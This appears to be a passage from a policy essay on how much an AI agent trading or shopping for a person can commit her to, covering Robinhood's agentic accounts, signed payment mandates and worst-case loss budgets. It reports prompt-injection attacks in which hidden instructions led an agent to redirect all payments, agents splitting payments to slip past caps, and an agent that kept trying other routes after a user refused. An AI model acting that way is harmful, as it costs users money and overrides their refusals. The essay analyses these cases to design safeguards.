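Under a rule like Europe's ban on CFD debt, the clients would still have lost the money in their accounts, but FCStone would have had to cover the other $35 million, giving it a much stronger reason to stop Cordier from selling so many options. American futures rules generally forbid brokers from promising to limit a customer's losses, so a European-style rule for such accounts would need an exception. As with the cap on electricity bills, brokers would also need enough capital to cover the losses beyond clients' accounts.

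The clients could have had a similar limit without any change in the law if Cordier had run a pooled fund with limited liability. Investors in such a fund normally can't lose more than they put in, because the fund itself owes anything beyond that. The same trades could then have cost the clients their whole investment without leaving them in debt.

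## What changes when the agent is an AI

Like the clients of OptionSellers.com, a customer who lets an AI agent trade for her doesn't know what it will buy. But Robinhood, one of the first large American brokers to allow this, makes the agent trade from a separate account, which largely limits how much she can lose.

### What Robinhood lets an agent do

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on May 27. A customer connects an AI agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and puts money into a dedicated account. The agent can read market data and place orders in that account. At first it could trade only shares. Robinhood soon added options, and by August it was adding crypto for eligible users, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*.

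In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, for people who don't want to connect their own. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer named the agent, chose one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and gave it instructions in plain English, which could be as simple as buying $200 of Ford shares.

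Most customers seem to be trying this with fairly small sums. Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agentic accounts in its second-quarter results, holding just over $100 million. Finder, a financial comparison site, gives a later count of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors in October that the accounts held over $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,250 per account, using Finder's count, and about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion Robinhood holds for all its customers.

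Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" almost 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's announcement says they used its tools that often, and using a tool can mean just looking up a price. Thirty million trades averaging $60 would come to $1.8 billion in a single day, more than the total since launch.

Robinhood also lets agents shop with a virtual credit card. The main terms are as follows.

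| | Agent in Robinhood's app | Outside agent | Shopping agent with a virtual card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approves each action | On by default, but she can turn it off | Still rolling out in November | Her choice, but she must set a monthly limit if she declines |
| Money it can use | The dedicated account | The dedicated account | The virtual card |
| What it can see | Her portfolio | All her Robinhood accounts | The virtual card's details and purchases |
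| Who bears the losses, according to Robinhood | The customer | The customer | The customer |

An agent can buy shares, but it can't trade futures, place orders that combine several options in one trade, or bet against shares by selling ones the customer doesn't own. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* tells customers that they assume all risk for the agent's orders and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Whether those words would protect Robinhood in a dispute is a separate legal question.

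Other companies offer similar services. Finder reports that Webull accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures and event contracts as well. Roberts says Public, eToro and Coinbase also accept outside agents, though Finder says Public keeps the AI inside its own app. SoFi's tool is more limited because it carries out a strategy the customer has already reviewed.

### How much the separate account protects her

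If the agent can only buy things outright with the $1,250 in the account, the customer can't lose more than $1,250. She can know this without understanding options or predicting what the agent will do. This makes her consent much easier to defend than that of Cordier's clients at OptionSellers.com. She is also in a better position than Griddy's customers, who knew the maximum price of electricity but not the maximum bill.

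The limit works only if the agent cannot borrow. An agent could use $1,250 of her money and a $1,250 loan to buy $2,500 of shares. If the shares fell 60% overnight, to $1,000, she would lose her whole balance and still owe $250.

Robinhood employees tested the in-app agent in July under an *AI Agent Agreement* that let them open the account as a margin account, which allows borrowing, and warned that they could lose more than they put in. The agreement covered a pre-release version, so customers' terms may differ. But whether a customer can borrow in the account affects her worst case more than anything else in the agreement, and she should be able to find the answer in one sentence.

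Options complicate the limit a little, because it is unclear whether agents can sell them as well as buy them. Finder describes the permitted trades as "long equities, options and crypto orders". If an agent can only buy options, the customer can lose no more than it pays for them. If it can also sell a put, but only with enough cash set aside to honour it, her loss still stays within her balance. She could lose $4,800 on the $50 share from the earlier example, but only if she had deposited about that much.

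The ban on multi-leg orders blocks some complicated trades, but it also blocks the spreads traders use to limit losses. The ban does little harm as long as every position is fully funded. It would be a bad rule for an account that allowed uncovered selling, because the agent couldn't sell an option and buy the protection in the same order.

Robinhood said at launch that it planned to add futures for agents. A futures contract can lose more than the deposit behind it, so a separate account wouldn't cap the loss unless the broker agreed to absorb the rest. A customer who opened her account when agents could trade only shares might still believe she could lose $1,250 at most. If Robinhood adds futures, it should ask for her consent again and not let her agent trade them unless she explicitly agrees.

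The separate account also doesn't limit her total losses, because she can refill it. If she adds $500 a month to replace what the agent loses, she can lose $6,000 in a year even though the account never holds much at once.

### Agreeing before the agent has chosen

She can know the most she could lose without knowing how likely she is to lose it. An agent told to "find good opportunities in technology" could spend $1,200 on shares in large companies. If they fell 10% in a week, she would lose $120. It could instead buy six call options at $200 each that expire on Friday. If the share price didn't rise above the price in the contract by then, she would lose all $1,200. Both purchases fit her instruction and the account's rules, so her consent to the account covers two very different risks.

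This is conduct ignorance, which only the clients of OptionSellers.com faced in the older cases. An AI agent may also pick a different exposure every day.

Having the customer approve each trade largely solves this problem, because she sees what the agent has chosen before it commits her. She then faces the older problem of understanding the trade. If the request shows only an option's name and price, she is in much the same position as any other retail options trader. It would help her a lot more if the request included the sentence "You will probably lose all $200, and can't lose more."

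Robinhood deserves credit for turning approvals on by default in its own app. But customers may turn them off, because the agent's most heavily advertised uses work badly with approvals. Robinhood plans to add *Loops*, standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. An agent that finds a trade at 3 a.m. can't do much if it must wait for the customer to wake up. Banks had to campaign to get customers to give up the overdraft default, but Robinhood may only need to offer a feature that is more useful without approvals. It also has some reason to want approvals off, since brokers earn money when customers trade.

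When approvals are off, disclosure can fail in a new way. The employee testing terms warn that the agent may trade when nobody is looking at the screen, so the tester may miss quotes and disclosures she would normally see, including legally required ones. The terms call this the tester's "voluntary choice", and in a sense it is, but she makes it once, before she knows which warnings she will miss.

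Some of those warnings go to the agent instead. Robinhood's June support page, *Trading with your agent*, lists a tool that lets an agent simulate a share order and receive warnings before placing it. This could be better than showing the warnings to a customer who never reads them, because the agent always reads them. But the agent loses no money if it ignores a warning, and the customer can't weigh a risk that the agent never mentions. A sensible rule would require the agent to pass on any warning about losses above an amount the customer has chosen.

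### Instructions that seem clear

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests that customers could, for example, tell an agent to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls 2% or more in one day. Most people would probably take this to mean at most one purchase a day. But an agent that checks the price every minute might buy again at each check while the share is still down 2%, and so spend $1,200 in 12 minutes. If the share later fell 40%, the customer would lose $480 instead of the $40 lost on a single purchase.

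A good model would probably notice the ambiguity and ask. But the customer can't easily tell beforehand whether hers would, and she may not notice that her instruction has two meanings until the agent acts on the wrong one.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists similar concerns. Agents may exceed the authority the user gave or meant to give, and a long chain of steps can make their decisions hard to trace. Ruppert also points out that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A human assistant might know that the $1,250 is next month's rent because his boss complained about her landlord at lunch. An AI agent can read her balances but won't have that information unless she provides it.

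Ruppert's observations are about agents that brokers use in their own business, not about retail customers. If anything, retail customers are worse placed to manage these risks, because they don't have the supervisors and compliance staff that a broker has.

### A record that starts again with each model

Outside agents have been trading on Robinhood for about six months, and its in-app agents for much less. The Information noted in July that the firms involved probably couldn't yet judge how well agents trade. The customer knows less than the firms do, and a clean record wouldn't help her much, because an agent with a 5% chance each year of emptying her account would have a 97.5% chance of not doing so in the first six months.

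Robinhood could find out much sooner whether an agent is that dangerous. Among 200,000 accounts open for six months, the 5% agent would empty about 5,000, and an agent with a 0.1% yearly chance would empty about 100. Mistakes such as misreading an instruction show up in the data sooner than storm losses do, because they are likely to affect customers at different times.

Robinhood's announcements give the number of agentic accounts, the money in them and how often agents use its tools, but not how customers have done. The share of these accounts that lost more than half their money would be far more useful to someone deciding whether to open one. Robinhood could publish that figure separately for each model and for accounts with and without approvals.

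Cordier's clients could at least look at what the same man had done for years. Companies replace their AI models often, and when a customer moves to a new model, the old one's good record is only rough evidence of how the new one will behave, even with the same instructions.

On the other hand, a company can put an AI agent through thousands of simulated crashes before any customer uses it, and repeat the tests when the model changes, which nobody could do with Cordier. Past crashes make poor tests because a model trained on accounts of March 2020 may have learned which shares recovered. Tests with made-up companies and prices avoid this problem, but they will miss whatever the designers didn't think of.

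### Experiments with agents that buy

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of test on shopping. AI buyers haggled with AI sellers over 100 real products, including cars, homes and electronics. Each buyer had a budget, and each seller knew the wholesale cost. The models came from several companies, and some were already old.

Some buying agents agreed to prices above their budgets, and some selling agents accepted deals that lost money. The price also depended significantly on which model each side used. A customer could therefore pay more because the shop's agent was better than hers, and the receipt would not show this.

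In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a larger market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents looked for things like a restaurant meal or a home repair. The best models made nearly ideal choices when the search gave them the right candidates, but they did much worse when they had to find good options among many. All the models were also far too quick to accept the first offer, which the researchers estimated gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

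The Microsoft team also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. When a business hid instructions in its messages, GPT-4o sent all its payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. A customer who chose between those two models by price or brand would not have known that their risks were very different.

Both experiments used models well behind the ones in Robinhood's app, so their error rates are poor evidence about today's agents. The experiments are better evidence that models differ a lot and that an agent told to stay under $500 may still go over unless its card enforces the limit. Both also involved ordinary purchases, whose cost is fixed when the agent buys. They didn't test whether an agent would accept a contract with a small chance of a huge bill, which is the most important question for tail risk.

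An AI agent's mistake with real money in February 2026 was closer to that kind of loss. Lobstar Wilde, a developer's experimental agent with its own crypto wallet, reportedly sent a stranger tokens worth about $250,000 on paper after he had asked for a few hundred dollars. The tokens were thinly traded, so nobody could have sold them all for that much. The agent also wasn't a product for ordinary customers. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can't transfer crypto, so they couldn't make this mistake.

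### Acting faster than the customer can watch

Robinhood warns customers that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also advertises that customers can disconnect an agent with one tap. Both statements can be true, but the one-tap disconnect offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent may act before the customer notices a problem.

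The customer has to notice a problem before she can stop the agent. Robinhood sends her a notification for every trade, which helps if she is awake and the agent trades twice a week. In the employee tests, automations could run as often as every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If the agent started buying the wrong share at 2 a.m., it might make 40 purchases and use up the cash in her account before she woke up and saw the notifications.

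Stopping the agent doesn't remove her existing exposure either. Under the employee terms, pausing an automation won't cancel an order Robinhood has already received. If the agent bought options that expire that afternoon, she has a few hours to decide whether to sell them, and she may not know what they are.

An AI agent's speed can help the customer. A human manager who realizes at midnight that a position is dangerous may do nothing until morning, whereas an agent can sell as soon as the market allows. Speed becomes a problem when the agent takes on risks quickly and the customer has to catch them just as quickly. It would be much safer to let the agent reduce her exposure at any hour but increase it only while she is available.

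### When many agents make the same mistake

Roberts suggests that trading agents might confer and move together into or out of an investment. They could also move together without conferring. Robinhood's app offers a handful of models, and customers can connect them to the same data services, including one that looks for shares attracting attention on social media. Thousands of agents could read the same data at the same time every morning and reach the same conclusion.

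Agentic accounts are currently too small, even together, to affect the whole market much. If they all sold everything, the sales would total about $250 million, which is trivial next to a normal day's trading in large American companies. They could affect the shares of small companies more. One of Robinhood's sample instructions asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If a tenth of the money, $25 million, went into one company whose shares normally trade $5 million a day, the agents would be trying to buy five days' worth of shares.

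The first customers would see a quick profit, which might look like evidence of the agent's skill. Customers whose agents bought last would pay the highest prices. If the agents later decided to sell, they would all need buyers at once. Griddy's customers had a similar problem when they tried to leave during the storm.

Each customer's risk therefore depends partly on how many other people use the same model for the same purpose. Customers can't find this out, and their agents probably can't either. Robinhood could, because it can see every agent's orders, just as FCStone could see all of Cordier's accounts. If Robinhood told customers that agents already held a large share of some small company, the customers would learn something they couldn't learn from a general warning about AI.

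Similar behaviour can also cost customers money in normal times. The Information points out that trading firms might find some agents' orders attractive because the firms can guess what those agents will do next. But agents might also react to news so fast that trading firms struggle to profit from their orders. Nobody seems to know yet which effect is larger.

### How an AI agent could improve consent

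So far AI has mostly made consent harder, but it could also fix several of the problems in the older cases. A paper disclosure has to suit every customer, so it gives a price or a percentage and leaves each person to work out what that means for their own finances. An agent that can see a customer's accounts can do the calculation for them. It could tell a Griddy customer that a day at the maximum price would cost her about $360, and that her $2,000 in savings would run out in less than six days.

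In the first month of an option-payment mortgage, an AI agent could tell the borrower that her $643 payment would jump to about $1,600 after four years. An options trader who sees a debt of thousands of dollars after an assignment could ask the agent what it means and learn within seconds that her real loss is $380. She could also keep asking questions at any hour.

There is decent evidence that AI can make difficult text easier to understand. Guidroz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification*, randomly gave 4,563 people either an original text or a version that a Google model had simplified, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher overall and 5.5 points higher on finance.

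These gains are real but modest. The FTC's redesigned mortgage form raised scores by 19 points, though the tests were too different for a close comparison. Simplifying text is only a small part of what an agent could do. It could also explain how a contract would affect a person's own budget and answer their questions. The experiment didn't test these uses, which seem the most promising, or whether readers made better decisions. A field trial of disclosures could test the effect on decisions by letting one group of customers discuss the plan with an AI.

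An AI's explanation can also be wrong. If it tells her she can't lose more than $200 when she can lose $4,800, she is worse off than if she had known she didn't understand. Companies could reduce this danger by having ordinary software calculate the maximum loss and letting the AI explain the number. The explanation is also more trustworthy if it comes from an agent whose provider earns nothing when she trades. Robinhood lets customers connect outside agents, so she could ask one for a second opinion.

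### Leaving in time

An AI agent's greatest advantage may be that it can keep watching a contract after the customer has forgotten about it. The household that saved $190 a year with Griddy saved about $16 a month. Leaving for a month because of a false alarm would have cost it roughly that much, while staying through the storm cost $1,313. If switching were free, leaving would make sense whenever the chance of such a storm in the coming month was above about 1.2%. Few people would check forecasts that carefully to save $16 a month, but an agent could do it every night.

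An AI agent would have had to switch retailers before the holiday weekend, because even the energy trader couldn't find a company to take him once it began. Switching also works best when few people do it. If agents for all 29,000 customers had tried to switch on the same evening, other retailers would probably have started refusing customers sooner.

Mortgages are a better use for an AI agent, because one borrower who refinances early usually doesn't stop another from doing the same. The German bank's single letter about higher rates did little to help the customers who knew least. An agent could strengthen a borrower's power to withdraw by tracking when her fixed rate ends, comparing offers and reminding her until she decides.

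An AI agent can provide most of the help a person needs without permission to spend her money. It can calculate the worst case, explain it and warn her when something changes, while she makes the commitments herself. This is slower, which matters in a fast market but very little for a mortgage. The case for letting the agent act alone is strongest when it can only get her out of risks she already has, as when a household tells its agent to leave a volatile electricity plan before a storm, and much weaker when it can take on new risks.

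## How to bound what an AI agent can commit a person to

Most people will want an agent not only to get them out of risks but also to shop, subscribe and perhaps trade while they are busy. Capping how much the agent may spend doesn't limit how much the user can lose, though it is the obvious safeguard and several companies already offer it.

### Why a spending limit is not a loss limit

A spending cap can block a safer trade while allowing a more dangerous one. Suppose a woman tells her agent never to spend more than $100 on an order. The agent then can't buy the $200 call option from the earlier example, which could cost her $200 at most. But it can still sell a put, because the sale brings in $200, and she could then lose $4,800.

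A limit of $50 per purchase would still let an agent spend $10,000 in a day by making 200 purchases. A cap on total daily spending would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop the agent from selling the put.

Shopping agents can cause the same problem without trading options. A free trial that turns into a $240 annual subscription costs nothing on the day the agent signs up, and joining a plan like Griddy's costs $9.99.

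### A budget for the worst case

A better rule limits the possible loss directly. Let L be the most the user could lose across all the agent's open commitments plus the one it proposes, and let B be a budget she has set. The agent may act alone only if L is no more than B. If L has no limit, the agent must either refuse the commitment or first buy a hedge that brings L within B.

Past losses also have to reduce B. Otherwise the agent could buy a $200 option every Friday and let each one expire worthless. L would never exceed $200, but she could lose $10,400 in a year. If each loss comes out of a $500 budget, the agent has to stop after two worthless options until she renews the budget. Routine shopping can have a separate budget, so groceries don't use this one up.

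A household with $2,000 in savings that wants to keep $1,500 for emergencies would set its budget B at $500. The table compares this budget with the $100 cap, considering each commitment separately.

| Proposed commitment | Money on the first day | Most she could lose | $100 cap per order | $500 worst-case budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a call on a $50 share | Pays $200 | $200 | Blocks | Allows |
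| Sell a put at $50 | Receives $200 | $4,800 | Allows | Blocks |
| Buy a put at $45, then sell one at $50 | Pays $80, receives $200 | $380 | Allows | Allows |
| Sell a call without owning the shares | Receives $200 | No limit | Allows | Blocks |
| Subscribe for at least 12 months at $15 a month | Pays $15 | $180 | Allows | Allows |
| Join a Griddy-type plan, using 40 kWh a day | Pays $9.99 | $10,800 for 30 days at the top price | Allows | Blocks |

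The third row works only if the agent trades in the right order. If it buys the $45 put first, L is $80 after that trade and $380 after the second. If it sells the $50 put first, L is $4,800 until the other trade goes through. The order also matters when closing the position, because selling the $45 put before buying back the $50 put would raise L to as much as $4,880. So the software has to check every trade, including those that seem to close a position. It also has to make sure the put she bought doesn't expire before the put she sold.

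For a subscription, L includes every payment up to the first date when she can definitely cancel. If she can cancel each month, L is $15, and the agent has to check the budget again at each renewal.

Under the Griddy-type plan, she could owe $360 a day, so a $500 budget covers about 33 hours. The agent could enroll her if another retailer had promised to take her within a day. Buying 40 kilowatt-hours a day in advance would help, but she would still need a cap on the bill itself, because if a freeze pushed her use to 45, she would owe an extra $45 a day, or $1,350 over a month.

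### When nobody can calculate the worst case

Even a contract with a maximum price may have no useful maximum loss. A house with a 48-kilowatt connection could in theory use 1,152 kilowatt-hours in a day, which would cost $10,368 at Griddy's top price. No ordinary household uses that much, so a sensible calculation would add a margin to her highest past use. But L would then be an estimate, and her loss in an unusual storm could exceed it.

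Someone who rents a car may be liable for a serious accident, so the rule, read literally, would stop an agent from renting one. A workable version would count scheduled payments, cancellation fees and market losses, leave accidents to insurance, and require the agent to ask the user about any type of contract that isn't on an approved list. The user could still be liable for accident costs that insurance doesn't cover, but people accept that risk when they rent a car themselves.

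The rule also ignores how likely a loss is. An agent that manages $50,000 in a broad share fund needs a $50,000 budget, because the fund could in theory become worthless. That budget would also let the agent put everything into options that expire on Friday. The user therefore needs separate budgets, such as $50,000 for broad funds and $500 for everything else.

Ordinary software outside the agent's control should do the calculation. An AI model can help read a contract, but if the same model also enforces the limit, it will approve its own mistake when it misses a clause.

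### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, already separates the checks from the model. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user therefore digitally signs a *mandate*, a record of what the agent may do, so that any later change to it can be detected.

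Suppose she wants a pair of gold sneakers for no more than $200 and won't be around when the agent finds them. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent turns her request into two draft mandates. One lists the acceptable items and shops, and the other sets limits on the payment.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows her the drafts. She confirms with something like a fingerprint, and the screen signs them.
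3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs the exact cart.
4. The agent signs two final mandates. Each contains a code calculated from the cart, which would no longer match if anyone changed the cart.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the final payment against her limits and releases a token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed and that it fits her list of items and shops. It then takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

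If the person is present at the end, she signs the final cart herself. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet her request can also require her to come back and confirm.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the limits she can sign, including a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget for repeated payments, how often the agent may pay, which shops it may pay, and when. In the sample mandate, the permission expires after an hour. A $50 limit per purchase and a $500 total budget would stop the 200 purchases.

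But this budget adds up only what the agent pays and leaves out what she could later owe. According to the AP2 documentation, the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly. That is roughly true when the agent buys sneakers, but false when it signs her up for an electricity contract, because the budget counts the $9.99 joining fee but not the later bills.

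AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so they could add one for the worst-case loss. The seller would have to state in the signed cart the most that the contract could cost and how long it takes to leave. Software could then compare the maximum cost with the user's remaining budget, and treat the cost as unlimited if the seller didn't state a maximum. If the seller understated it, the user would have the seller's signature as evidence.

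### What the signatures leave unproved

A signed mandate is good evidence of what a person approved, but not of what she understood. It also doesn't prove that the agent turned her request into the right limits, because she may miss a mistake when she reviews them before signing. Luitel suggests keeping her original words alongside the structured version so that an investigator can compare them. AP2 leaves the procedure for disputes to others, and who pays when limits fail must be decided separately.

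BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival design from a banking standards group, criticizes an earlier version of AP2 because a compromised agent could keep running until someone noticed. Short expiry periods help. But a mandate to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale might have to last for months, so the person delegating also needs a way to cancel it that takes effect before the next payment, as Goodwin recommends.

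Few shoppers have this protection yet. Lumar, which tracks standards for AI agents, listed early AP2 pilots in late July 2026 but no verified use by outside companies in live systems. The card industry is working on its own version. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction and enforce matching limits, according to Goodwin. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a card standards body, is developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the customer authorized.

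### When valid payments add up to too much

An agent's payment can pass every check and still take a person's spending past the limit they had in mind. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems that let AI agents pay each other over blockchains, and found that rules on individual payments can fail when an agent repeats, splits or cleverly times its payments. With a $100 cap on each payment, for example, an agent could buy a $600 camera in six instalments. With a $500 monthly budget, it could spend $500 on January 31 and another $500 on February 1.

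Users typically grant such permission once, and nobody asks them again as the payments accumulate. Zhang and colleagues call the result a gap between "formal permission and substantive consent", but they don't measure how often it happens. Some of the wallets in the survey can enforce limits on running totals, which would address the camera case. A limit on the total over any 30-day period would address the two payments around the end of January.

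Running totals are harder to enforce than limits on single payments, because someone has to keep track of every earlier payment. Farigate, a small company that sells software for checking agents' actions, records AP2's total budgets and limits on repetition but doesn't enforce them yet. AP2 relies mainly on the shopping agent's own code to keep the agent from using one mandate for several purchases at once. Payment companies may reject the duplicates but don't have to. If none rejected them, a hijacked agent could use a $200 mandate to buy five $200 carts, spending $1,000.

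An agent can also overspend by making two legitimate payments at once. If it tries to make two $300 payments at the same moment from a $500 budget, each check may show $500 available, and the agent spends $600. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reserves the money before each payment, so only $200 would be available for the second. The paper comes from the company that sells the system and describes its architecture, so it is better evidence that the problem can be solved than that this product works.

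The same method can control *sub-agents*, which an agent uses for parts of a job. If an agent with a $500 budget gives each of five sub-agents a $500 limit, together they could spend $2,500. If all five must reserve money from one shared $500 budget, they can't spend more than $500 in total. Luitel would also keep any authority an agent passes on within the original limit. If the budget is meant to cover the worst case, each sub-agent should reserve the most the person could lose from its commitment, not just the price.

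*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that checks payments against limits on each payment and on total spending, and keeps the running totals where the agent can't change them. Payments that fail a check go to the user. Wang hypothesizes that the checks will block at least 90% of unauthorized payments while interrupting no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but the paper only describes how to test this.

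These designs can't account for agents from other companies. If a person uses three agents from different companies, each with a $500 budget, she could lose $1,500 in total. She can still calculate that maximum by adding the budgets, which she couldn't do if one agent had no loss limit.

### Defaults that do most of the work

The right defaults can make the calculation almost unnecessary. A separate account like Robinhood's limits her trading losses to the balance, as long as the agent can't borrow or sell options and the account doesn't refill automatically. An automatic refill would give the agent a larger budget than she agreed to.

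A blanket ban on selling options blocks some harmless trades, such as selling a call on 100 shares she already owns. The $200 she receives would lower her possible loss from $5,000 to $4,800, although she would give up any gain above $50 a share. The worst-case rule would allow this trade if her budget already covered the shares. A ban is a good starting point, but software that can reliably calculate L could replace it.

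The agent's permission should also expire, perhaps after 30 days. But expiry, like revocation, leaves existing commitments in place, so the agent could sign a 12-month contract on day 29 and leave her paying for almost a year after its permission ended. By default, the agent should have to ask her before agreeing to anything that lasts longer than its permission.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

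When a commitment would exceed the budget, the agent can stop and ask. How well this protects the person depends on whether she reads the request. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask programmers before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

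Users approve 97% of the requests from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. Tests with dangerous requests are more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports figures from Anthropic in which testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker caught 89% of the same commands.

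Anthropic had a reason to publish these numbers, since it was making the automatic checker the default. Computer commands are also harder to judge than "buy shoes for $50", though "sell one July 50 put" is no clearer to most people.

People approved fewer bad requests in a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 40% of those that went beyond its task. That rate is still too high for approval to work as a hard limit. If each decision were independent, an agent that made three such requests would have at least one approved 78% of the time.

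The same experiment gives reason to doubt that users will write good rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Choosing a dollar budget may be easier than writing rules about an agent's actions, but someone should test this before relying on it.

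Asking users for approval more often can backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that fewer approval requests help only if the remaining ones matter. In its tests with simulated users, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some coding tools that let the agent work freely inside a boundary and ask only before crossing it, and others that ask once about a whole plan. People seem to read plans, since Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of them. A worst-case budget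 would be a good boundary for spending, and the agent could present a week's shopping as one plan.

A refusal should also cover other ways of getting the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, one person refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other ways. If the user turns down a $300 purchase, the agent shouldn't be able to split it into three purchases of $100. If she doesn't answer, the request should lapse.

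Companies can test whether customers evaluate proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to decide and how often they reject a proposal, and planting bad proposals that the system blocks even if someone approves them. For example, a broker could occasionally show customers a test request to sell an uncovered call, which exposes the seller to unlimited loss. If most customers approved it, the broker would have little basis for treating an approval as consent to that risk.

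### What the user should see

The tenth $50 purchase looks just like the first, even if it uses up the budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes organizing requests around consequences for a similar reason: a permitted step can complete something the user has forbidden. A request about money should therefore give the new total, as in "This brings your possible loss to $480 of your $500 limit."

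The request should also state how long it takes to get out of the commitment. For a Griddy-type plan, it might read, "You could owe $360 a day, and leaving could take four days." If nobody knows how long leaving will take, the request should state that, and the software should assume the worst case.

Before a person raises an agent's budget, she should have to show that she understands the new limit. If she has $2,000 in savings and wants to raise the budget from $500 to $5,000, the software could ask how much she would owe if the agent lost the full $5,000. The answer is $3,000, because her savings would cover only $2,000. This tests her understanding better than asking her to repeat the $5,000 figure, which she could copy from the screen.

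Wang's design requires a fingerprint or similar check before a limit goes up. That helps prove who agreed, but not what she understood. The question should also appear on a screen that the agent can't control, because an agent with access to her browser could fill in "$3,000" for her.

No published study seems to have tested dollar-loss warnings or questions like this one for AI agents, so companies should run field trials of them, as with any other disclosure.

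### How each position would set the controls

People who disagree about consent could use the same software with different settings. The table gives plausible settings for each position.

| Control | Disclosure and free choice | Limits and safe defaults | Provider responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case budget | Any amount, or none | Starts at $500 and can't exceed what she could pay | The provider guarantees it and pays any excess |
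| Borrowing and sold options | Allowed after a clear warning | Off at first, and never with an unlimited loss | Allowed if the provider covers losses beyond the account |
| Approval | Her choice | Required for anything outside the budget | The provider chooses when to ask and tests whether it works |
| Disclosure | The main protection | A condition for raising the limit | Evidence of what she authorized |
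| Main cost | Some users lose far more than they expected | Some informed users miss good deals | Higher fees and fewer services |

Supporters of free choice could accept the worst-case budget as a tool, because a reliable limit gives a user more control over her agent. They would object to making it compulsory, since a $500 budget would block even the good version of the $20 plan. A family with $50,000 could quickly raise its budget to allow the plan, but a household with $2,000 couldn't. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this is a drawback of the rule or its purpose.

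Approvals take time. If an agent asks ten questions a week and each takes two minutes, the user spends about 17 hours a year answering them, compared with less than two hours a year for one question a week. Anthropic found that business users of its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes than other users, though the people who choose that mode may differ in other ways. Goodwin sees the same trade-off in shopping, where asking the user to review each seller's terms would reduce disputes but make the service less attractive.

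Many of the useful things an agent does expose the user to very little risk. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists comparing prices, challenging unfair charges and managing subscriptions among the benefits that users lose when platforms block their agents. A worst-case budget would barely restrict these tasks, but requiring approval at every step would remove much of their benefit.

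A provider that had to pay for losses above the budget would have a strong reason to calculate L carefully. It would also have a reason to refuse any contract it couldn't easily price, because it would bear the rare loss but get none of the savings. Its agents might then turn down a Griddy-type plan even for a customer who could afford a week at the maximum price and would save $190 in a normal year.
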